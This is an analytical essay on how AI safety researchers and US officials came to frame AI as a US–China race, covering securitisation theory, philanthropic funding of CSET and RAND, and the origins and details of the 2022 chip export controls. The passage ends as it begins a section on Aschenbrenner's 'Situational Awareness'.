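# How AI safety researchers and officials came to describe AI as a US–China race

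## What the race framing claims, and what could explain its adoption

AI safety is a field of research and policy on the severe harms that advanced artificial intelligence might cause, including loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. For years, many people in the field saw an international race to build powerful AI as one of the more likely causes of disaster. Some of them now argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Governments have moved in a similar direction, and in 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names.

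The race framing is the view that the US and China are competing to lead in advanced AI and that the US must stay ahead. It is now common in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace it from a 2024 congressional advisory commission to President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The commission wanted a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most mental work.

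Someone who starts describing AI as a US–China race may have changed their beliefs or only the words they use. An institution may adopt the framing because different people now speak for it. Knowing exactly which belief is supposed to have changed helps distinguish these cases.

### Three separate claims

People who discuss AI and security tend to conflate three claims. The first, the national-security framing, is that AI risks are threats to the state because an AI system might help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. This claim need not involve China. The second is that the US must stay ahead of China. The third is that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals.

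A biosecurity official might believe that a chatbot will soon be able to guide a hobbyist through making a dangerous virus. She would call this a national-security threat and want the government to test every powerful model before its release. She would not care whether the model was American or Chinese, since an American lead protects nobody from the misuse of an American model. She might also think superintelligence is a fantasy. She would accept the national-security claim but have no reason to accept the other two claims.

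In practice, people combine these claims in other ways. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, still spoke of winning the race, by which he meant that the world would run on American technology. On this view the US must lead, but no country gains permanent dominance. Rendall and colleagues hold nearly the reverse view. They take seriously the possibility that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, but conclude that the US should avoid provoking a race because the AI itself might end up in charge.

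The claim about staying ahead also varies in strength. An article in Lawfare grants that American superiority in AI can bring benefits at the margin, but objects that the race framing turns those benefits into imperatives that override ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Versions of the claim can differ on method too, since a country can try to keep a lead by building faster or by slowing its rival down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) specifically attacks the view that major powers serve their own interest by accelerating, which it calls "AGI Racing". A supporter of US export rules on advanced chips might reject that view and still want the US to stay ahead.

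Most of the urgency in the race framing comes from the idea of decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, in a post on the forum LessWrong written at the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument built on it into four steps:

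- AI that confers such an advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the US to have it.
- The US can build it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it remains the best American bet even after rivals react.

People usually debate the last step and treat the others as background. The last step does not follow from the others, because China might respond to an American project by starting its own, or by striking before the American one succeeds. The US could then end up ahead of China but worse off than if it had never started.

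The step about feasibility is also weaker than it looks. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US was far stronger than its opponents but failed to impose the outcome it wanted. It has no comparable advantage over China today. Advocates can reply that superintelligence would create an unprecedented gap, and some analysts worry that it could neutralise a nuclear deterrent by locating an enemy's submarines or perfecting missile defence. Rendall and colleagues also report objections to this argument. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The question remains open, but doubt about it is no reason to be reassured about AI in general, since a system might be able to wreck a civilisation without being able to give one government reliable control of the world.

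### The earlier view: racing as a source of danger

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was an early statement of the older position. They both worked at Cambridge and wrote the paper in November 2017, the year China announced its aim of leading the world in AI. They distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. The dangers they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked how researchers should respond and looked for other ways of describing the rush to powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics.

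Talk of an AI race can affect how AI is developed even if no race exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that when people see AI research as a fierce competition, the considerations that slow it down start to look like impediments, and developers drop them. In *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, warns that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect investment in safety, and that race dynamics raise the risk of miscalculation between them.

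An actual race causes harm through the incentives it creates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, lists the AI race among the main sources of catastrophe. Each nation or company rushes to protect its own position, and these individually sensible decisions together leave everyone worse off, much as in the nuclear arms race. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, thought even this comparison was too optimistic. One side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be against a country's interests even if it cares only about itself.

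Governance researchers have formally modelled the same worry. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two states compete to deploy a technology that endangers both. In each period, a state either builds with the knowledge it has or waits until it understands the technology better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind can overtake. The paper examines how the knowledge gap between the states, the performance each must give up for safety, and their hostility affect when they cut corners. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that similar modelling by Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. A reader could also take the first result as a reason to want one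 side comfortably ahead.

By the early 2020s the older view had become something like a social norm, at least among effective altruists, whose movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. The EA Forum's *AI race* page says that public figures may create a hazard by describing AI as winner-take-all. When the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, covered US–China competition in its newsletter in August 2023, a reader wrote to object and then published the complaint as *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*. Papers and forum posts show that race talk needed defending among effective altruists, but it is hard to tell from them how large a share of the field felt this way.

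These critics already knew the case for an American lead. Grace's article tries to answer the argument that if a careful lab pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may end up controlling the future. Someone could keep every belief about the dangers of racing and still honestly come to favour a US lead by revising one factual estimate, the chance that the rival will press on whatever the US does. Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed.

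### How an issue becomes a security threat

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for the wider process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver developed the idea in 1989 from the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, which are utterances that perform an action, such as "I bequeath my watch to my brother". Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

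Baele and Thomson describe the sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A "securitising actor" declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", the thing to be protected. Political leaders, bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups can all do this. An audience must then accept both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures the actor proposes. If it does, officials may act outside normal political procedure; otherwise, the issue stays in ordinary politics. With AI in the US, the actor might be a company executive or a safety researcher, the audience might be Congress or the White House, and the measure might be a crash programme to build AGI under government control.

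In the older safety view, the referent object is humanity and the threat is AI. In the national-security framing, the referent object becomes the state, but the threat is still what AI can do. In the race framing, the referent object is the United States or the democracies, and the threat is China with better AI. A speaker can move from the safety view to the race framing while using the word "existential" throughout.

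Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde declined to judge whether any given threat was real, so saying that someone has securitised AI leaves open whether the fear is sound. They thought securitisation was usually bad because it closes down debate, but they allowed that it had "tactical attractions" for people who could not otherwise get attention for environmental problems. For years, AI safety researchers had much the same difficulty getting attention for their concerns.

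The original theory has many critics. *WMD, WMD, WMD* points out an ambiguity in the 1998 book. If the audience has to be convinced, then the speaker is persuading people, which differs from performing an act that is complete once the words are spoken. Floyd records a more practical objection, that in liberal democracies those who securitise an issue do not always take exceptional measures. This fits AI, where much of the response so far has been regulations, budgets and new offices.

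The most important gap here concerns motive. In *Security and the Environment*, Floyd argues that analysts using the original theory can only repeat the reasons that securitising actors themselves give. She proposes looking at who benefits. If officials' actions match their words, it is reasonable to suppose that they meant to protect what they said they were protecting. If the two don't match, and the officials gain funding or a reason to exist, that gain is a more likely motive. The Clinton administration declared the environment a security issue but did not act accordingly, and Floyd concludes that the administration itself was the beneficiary.

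He and Heeks apply the concept of securitisation to AI and find that it largely drives the comparison of US–China AI rivalry to the Cold War. They cite critics who say this comparison serves technology firms and defence contractors. Transformer makes a similar charge against American AI companies, but allows that some advocates are true believers. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent of the 2018 critique. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, backed think tanks that the article credits with shaping US chip policy. Knowing who benefits from the race framing is useful evidence, but it cannot settle why people adopted it, since people also benefit from positions they hold sincerely.

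### Five explanations

Suppose a researcher opposed racing in 2020, joined a defence ministry in 2022, and by 2024 was saying that the US must stay ahead of China. One explanation is capture, meaning that she has taken on the institution's priorities through contact, status or reward, without evidence that would justify the change. She need not be cynical or even aware of the influence. Her colleagues talk about China every day, the people whose respect she wants take the rivalry for granted, and after two years she takes it for granted too.

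Reasoned change means that a person adopts the race framing because of new evidence or arguments, perhaps about Chinese laboratories or how little time remains, and would drop it if the evidence turned against it. To an observer, this looks the same as adopting the framing for other reasons. A person who adopts it for good reasons but then stops considering new evidence is harder to classify.

It is also possible that her beliefs never changed. She may have concluded that officials will fund the testing of AI systems if the argument for it is about China, but not if it is about humanity. This is tactical wording, which means using security language to get safety measures considered without changing one's own beliefs. It is risky because the audience does not know the speaker's private reservations and may act on what she says.

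The remaining explanations, selection and imposed change, apply more to institutions than to individuals. In selection, an institution hires and promotes people who already favour the race framing, so its output changes even if no one on staff changes their mind. In imposed change, political superiors set a new name or mission and staff comply whatever they think, so a press release announcing a new mission is poor evidence of what they believe.

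These explanations can combine. A minister may impose a new mission, after which sceptics leave, believers apply, and some of those who stay come to accept the official view through conversations with colleagues.

### Five tests, and what they can prove

No test can show directly why someone adopted the race framing. The five tests below are meant to distinguish capture from reasoned change, the two explanations that are hardest to tell apart, but each test can mislead.

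| Test | Favours capture | Favours reasoned change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The shift follows entry into government or defence circles | The shift comes before entry, or follows a public event | New insiders also see new evidence |
| Evidence cited | Vague, old or missing | Specific, recent and open to checking | Some of it may be secret |
| Equally informed outsiders | They did not shift | They shifted too | Outsiders have loyalties of their own |
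| Costs borne | The new position brings money, access or promotion | The new position costs the person something | Sincere views can pay well |
| Response to counter-evidence | The person ignores it or finds a fresh reason for the same conclusion | The person adjusts the position | Good counter-evidence may be scarce |

Timing is the easiest evidence to establish and the most tempting to read too much into. If a researcher adopted the race framing before she took a government job, that counts against capture by that job. But selection would produce the same sequence, because the ministry may have hired her for that view.

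The evidence people cite is a better guide to why they hold a view when the claim is factual. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 claimed that the Chinese government intended to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence for this. The lack of evidence removes the most direct support for reasoned change, but it does not prove capture, since people with good reasons sometimes write bad reports.

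Suppose we know only that the invented researcher's position shifted after she joined the ministry. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that such a shift has probability 0.6 if capture is the true explanation and 0.5 if reasoned change is. If an observer starts with even odds between the two, the shift changes the odds to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2 to 1, in favor of capture. The suspicious timing therefore raises the observer's probability of capture from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

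Capture becomes more likely if equally informed people outside government did not shift. That might have probability 0.6 under capture and 0.2 under reasoned change, because evidence good enough to persuade her should have persuaded most of them. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 to 1, and the probability of capture rises to 3.6/4.6, about 78%. The comparison with outsiders changes the odds far more than the date of the job does.

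The second step is valid only if the two observations are independent given the explanation, and they may well not be. If her change was reasoned and came only after she joined, a likely cause is classified material that outsiders could not read, so it is no surprise that their views did not shift. If the probability of their not shifting, given reasoned change, is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1 and the observer stays at 55%. The claim "If you had seen what I have seen" is sometimes true, but a critic without a security clearance has few ways to check it.

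Leaving out an explanation also distorts the result. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely, and tactical wording, like capture, would produce each of the two observations with probability 0.6. If we use the original figures and again treat the two observations as independent, capture and tactical wording each come out at about 44%, and reasoned change at 12%. More evidence about dates or outsiders will never separate capture from tactical wording, but a record of what she said to colleagues when no official was in the room might.

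## From existential-risk research to the 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies, and many foreign ones, from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Several officials who designed the policy came from CSET, a Georgetown think tank created with money from a foundation worried about catastrophic AI risk. Critics concluded that money meant for AI safety had produced a more hostile policy towards China. The officials had published and testified on the subject before joining the White House, so readers can check much of this account against the dates.

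### What the funder paid for

Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, granted Georgetown $55 million in January 2019 to launch CSET. The foundation explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It counted arms-race dynamics among the dangers of advanced AI and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make those dangers much worse. The foundation still held the older safety view in 2019 and wanted policymakers to hear it.

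Open Philanthropy chose security insiders to carry the message. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and the foundation checked his reputation with defence and intelligence leaders. It listed seven colleagues on his founding team. Four had held national-security posts in government, including a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. One of the seven, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The team might raise safety concerns in the Pentagon, but it might also lead CSET, which was funded for safety, to take up the Pentagon's concern with China. Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation of AI among the grant's risks, but not the chance that CSET would encourage the pursuit of superiority.

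The foundation also wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and in August the foundation granted CSET another $38.9 million. An article on CSET's website gives the amount as $42 million, but either figure brings the foundation's total funding for CSET to more than $100 million.

Matheny became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, in July 2022. Open Philanthropy then began giving RAND money for him to spend at his discretion. It said it made the first gift because his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. The October 2023 gift helped pay for a new centre for China studies, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a grant record published by Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

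| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated use | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55m | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8m | General support, especially on AI and security | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9m | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | January 2022 | $2.9m | Fellows in AI and biosecurity policy | Open Philanthropy |
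| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5m | Policy training, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5m | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5m | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Probably July 2024 | $5m | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6m | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
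| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5m | Training, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Undated | $14m | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |

The RAND gifts in the table total $46 million, or $32 million without biosecurity. All the gifts with known dates came after the chip controls, so those gifts cannot have helped produce the controls.

Much the same applies to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people in emerging technology and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had been a researcher at CSET. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, the largest grant Horizon received between 2022 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's fellowship did start before the controls. Five of its 15 fellows for 2022 went to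 Congress or federal agencies, but none to the Commerce Department or the National Security Council (NSC), where officials were writing the chip rules.

These programmes matter more for what came after the 2022 decision. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. By supporting such programmes, a funder can change who works on AI in Washington without changing the mind of anyone already there. For the 2022 decision itself, the relevant funding is CSET's.

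### Three careers

Matheny is the only one of the three main figures with a documented past in existential-risk research. He worked in global health and then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In his 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, he argued that even small reductions in that risk could be worth a great deal of money. He joined IARPA in 2009 and directed it from 2015 to 2018. He then led CSET until March 2021, worked on technology and national security in the White House until June 2022, and moved to RAND the next month.

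In September 2020, before he joined the White House, he urged the House Budget Committee to back multilateral export controls on the equipment used to make advanced chips. In March 2023, after he had left, he warned in Senate testimony that the US might lose its lead in AI because China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. His position looks much the same before and after his time in the White House, but by 2020 he had already spent about nine years in intelligence research. Showing whether government work changed his view of China would require evidence of what he thought before 2009, and the paper about the cost of preventing extinction provides little.

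Ben Buchanan's background was in the study of cyber conflict. In his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, he argued that states break into one another's networks partly to defend themselves, and that the targeted state cannot easily tell this from preparation for an attack. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he was among the CSET scholars who co-wrote reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, although his book's argument suggests that China would treat even a defensive technology ban as a hostile act. He joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI. In a *New York Times* interview in March 2025, two months after leaving, he told Ezra Klein that continued American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security.

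Tarun Chhabra served on President Obama's NSC staff before CSET existed. In February 2019 the Brookings Institution published his paper *The China Challenge, Democracy, and U.S. Grand Strategy*, which already presented the US–China rivalry as partly a contest between democracy and authoritarian rule. He co-wrote reports on chip controls at CSET, returned to the NSC in 2021, and by December 2025 was head of national security at the AI company Anthropic. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls and got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to support them.

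So Buchanan and Chhabra both seem to have formed their views before they joined the Biden White House. Chhabra, in particular, is a poor example of a safety researcher who came to favour an American lead, because his earliest published work was about China.

### How a recommendation became a rule

The Trump administration had put most of the legal tools in place. In 2019 it added the Chinese technology company Huawei to the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. Companies got round this by arguing that goods which never passed through the US were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if their production depends on American technology. It could then stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most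 advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told The Wire China that his colleagues realised that the US controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown it had the legal tools to cut China off.

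The commission published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Matheny was a member. It found that the US was not sufficiently prepared to compete in AI and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics. Transformer reports that it also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Many of the commissioners came from the technology industry, which would have gained business from some of this advice. That is a reason to examine the spending proposals closely, but it applies less to export controls, which reduce chip companies' sales.

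By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, McGuire and Saif Khan, CSET's most prolific writer on chip controls, had all joined the administration. They had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. President Biden told his team to keep the controls narrow, though he told them to "Go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. He had approved the plan by early 2022.

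A crisis over Taiwan sped up the release of the chip controls. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Former officials say that the exercises made their work more urgent, and that they also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. The president had approved the controls months earlier, so the crisis can explain their timing but not the decision to impose them.

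The final policy was also broader than the commission's proposal. The plan had begun with chipmaking equipment, and officials extended it to the AI chips themselves. In September 2022 Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The people who devised the security approach may have done so before they took White House jobs, but it became more ambitious once they were in government. The published accounts do not establish whether this was due to new intelligence, Sullivan's preferences, or the discovery that the law allowed broader controls.

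### What the controls restricted

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule applied to chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster, which mattered because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together.

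Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the line. Its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 passed both thresholds easily. Exporters needed a licence to send such chips to China, and the department would normally refuse it. The foreign direct product rule extended this to chips made outside the US. Nvidia and AMD, the other leading American designer of AI chips, had already received letters restricting exports of their best chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that the public first learned of these restrictions on 1 September.

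A second set of limits was meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. Suppliers needed a licence to send American equipment to Chinese factories that could produce any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometre level or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 or more layers.

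Factories also depend on engineers to install and repair their machines. The rule therefore required "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production at these factories, even if no American product was involved. An American engineer working for a Chinese chipmaker could break US law by continuing in the same job without a licence.

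Nvidia soon designed chips it could still sell to China. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it fell outside the rule. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed condition, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls.

The department also added a test for smaller chips, because a buyer could combine many of them to do the work of a large one. The test divided a chip's processing score by its area in square millimetres to get its density, and it covered any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A chip scoring exactly 1,600 was therefore covered if its area was about 270 square millimetres or less. The update also covered the overseas branches of companies headquartered in China.

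Officials disagreed about which chips to restrict. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800. According to The Wire China, the other three agencies involved and the White House rejected the idea, though Raimondo supported other parts of the tighter controls. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total sales fell from 21% to 13%.

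### The reasons officials gave

The Commerce Department's official justification for the rule was military. It wrote that China used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to analyse effects on the battlefield. It also mentioned surveillance of citizens. Sullivan made a broader argument that defended the race framing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* summarises it as the claim that a large lead in "force multiplier" technologies such as AI was a matter of national security.

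Neither argument was about humans losing control of AI. Transformer attributes the restrictions on China's chips partly to fear of AGI and of the decisive strategic advantage it might bring. But it also reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the rule. Former CSET staff may have been thinking about AGI earlier. Concerns about weapons and technological leadership fit the dates better than fear of AGI as an explanation of why the president and four departments agreed to the controls.

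Some people also doubt the military reason. Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's 2025 AI plan, called it "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that China's army would get the AI it wanted with or without a particular Nvidia chip, and that the controls were really about economic competition. His argument is strongest against rules covering ordinary commercial chips, and the Trump administration's later chip deals with China gave it some support. It is weaker evidence of what officials believed in 2022, because Ball did not help write those controls and a control can serve an economic purpose that its drafters did not intend.

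A common objection was that the controls would push China into making its own advanced chips. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* argues in response that China had decided to replace American chip technology two years before Trump took office, and that his sanctions strengthened its resolve. If so, American restraint in 2022 would not have ended that ambition, though it might have made it less urgent and reduced Chinese buyers' demand for domestic chips.

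### The charge against effective altruists

The best-known case that AI safety money lay behind all this appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that Biden gave effective altruist think tanks easy access to the White House, and that they used it to promote a hawkish policy by presenting AI as a new arms race. It claims that the October 2022 controls showed every sign of CSET's careful direction, because CSET alumni in senior posts had long wanted to use export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

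He had made a longer version of the argument in the magazine in May 2023, aimed at "longtermists", who think improving the distant future is a moral priority. That article named Schmidt, Matheny and others, including Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance in Oxford and wrote a CSET paper on export controls in February 2020. The article also claimed that the controls had failed to slow Chinese AI research and had badly damaged supply chains.

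Effective altruists debated the 2023 article on their movement's forum, and some conceded a good deal. One commenter rejected most of the article but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and that rising tension with China was a real worry. He thought that whether CSET's contribution was good depended on how dangerous one believed AI to be.

He was much less impressed by the economic claims. The article gave no evidence that the controls had damaged supply chains, and China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market or less. Most chip factories had spare capacity, and memory-chip makers' profits had fallen because of an ordinary downturn. He pointed out that the article attributed both a shortage and a glut of chips to the controls. He expected the controls' effect on Chinese AI to grow, since the gap would widen between the best chips and those China could legally buy.

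The longest argument was about who counted as a longtermist. Several commenters said that Schmidt did not, since he had spent his career in technology and seemed to see AI as a weapon America should get first. Another replied that this was too convenient. They argued that organisations with longtermist origins kept becoming competitors in AI, and that if people influenced by the movement often did harm, outsiders should hold it against the movement, whatever those people called themselves. A third said this argument was stronger for Matheny than for Schmidt.

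Jacobin is right that CSET mattered. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the most influential institutions outside government on this question. But "direction" is too strong a word. The Trump administration had already restricted Huawei and chipmaking equipment, Sullivan and Biden wanted the policy, and both parties in Congress applauded it, with Republicans asking for more. Alan Estevez, who ran the export-control bureau, had spent a long career in defence, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Washington would probably have tightened chip controls on China without effective altruist money. CSET supplied people who knew the supply chain well enough to tighten them quickly and on a large scale.

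### Chhabra's case to the Senate

On 2 December 2025, three years after the rule, its main architect, by then an employee of an AI company, defended it to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025) said in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap in AI. He repeated Sullivan's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, and said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

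Chhabra argued that energy, talent and compute decide who leads in AI, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. China, he said, added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the US, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. Its manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers, mainly in Taiwan, produced American designs in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Chhabra therefore wanted to keep the existing limits, close loopholes in the equipment rules and deny China chips of the H200 class, the generation just below Nvidia's best.

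Chhabra gave specific evidence that China lacks chips, citing testimony by serving Trump officials and an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, acknowledged gaps in core AI technologies. The evidence for his account of China's aims is weaker. He told senators that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. Xi's call to catch up in AI is compatible with that, but one would also expect it from a government that simply dislikes depending on a rival. The chip shortage shows that controls can hurt China, but the case for hurting it depends on what China would do with the chips and how it responds to losing them.

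Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has its own reasons for supporting the controls, so the views Chhabra expressed before 2021 are better evidence of what he believes than his testimony on the company's behalf. His main point was the same in both.

### Socialised by government, or chosen beforehand?

Selection fits the timing better than the simplest version of capture does. The leading figures argued for restricting China's access to chip technology before they entered the Biden White House, some of them in published reports and Matheny in testimony to Congress. Open Philanthropy looked for people whom the security establishment respected, and the administration then hired from the group it had assembled. A grant intended to discourage the pursuit of superiority could therefore help staff a policy of keeping the largest possible lead without anyone changing their mind.

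The same facts are also consistent with an earlier, slower kind of capture. Matheny had worked in the intelligence world since 2009, and Chhabra had served on the NSC staff under Obama, so both had plenty of time to absorb the habits of those institutions before CSET opened. Their views were settled by 2021, but the early opinions needed to tell whether those institutions had changed them are missing.

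A person worried about AI safety could also support slowing China, on the grounds that a country with a comfortable lead can take time to work on safety, whereas one that fears being overtaken may not. This argument would reconcile the funder's 2019 warning with the 2022 controls, since the US can cut off a rival's chips without building faster itself. But it holds only if the government uses the lead to be careful. In the autumn of 2022, no US law required AI companies to test their most powerful models before release, so the controls protected the lead without ensuring that companies would use it for safety.

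Comparing the officials with equally informed outsiders is close to impossible. The officials had access to classified intelligence about China's weapons programmes and chip industry, and the people with similar access mostly worked in the same security institutions. Raimondo's department is the closest comparison. It saw much of the same material and wanted a somewhat looser limit, but it also has to protect American business, so its disagreement may reflect its own loyalties.

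The clearest financial rewards for the security approach, the grants to CSET and RAND, came from a funder concerned with AI safety. This reverses the usual account, in which a safety researcher gradually adopts the Pentagon's opinions because the Pentagon pays. Only colleagues and private papers could reveal how the approach affected each person's standing and promotion inside government.

The officials' response to counter-evidence is the hardest to judge. When Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits, the officials tightened the limits. When Chinese AI companies continued to make progress, Chhabra argued in 2025 for stricter enforcement and asked senators where the US would be without the controls. His question is fair, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. A supporter would take slow Chinese progress as a sign that the controls work and fast progress as a sign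 that they have gaps. To tell whether the controls' architects would ever change course, one would need a forecast from 2022 of what failure would look like, and the public justification for the rule did not include one.

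## Two strategy papers by safety researchers: "Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy"

The officials who designed the chip controls wanted a large American lead in AI, but they did not publicly explain how a lead would keep humans in control of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job as a safety researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation in June 2024 in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the US must stay well ahead of China in developing superintelligence so that it has time to make it safe. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, and two technology executives published a rival paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They largely agreed with Aschenbrenner about how fast AI might advance and how much military power it might bring, but they concluded that the US should not race to build superintelligence.

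### Aschenbrenner's career and interests

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. A short biography from Aalborg University, which assigns his essay to students, lists Columbia University, OpenAI and then finance, but no government post. If the biography is complete, his concern about China did not come from working at a security agency.

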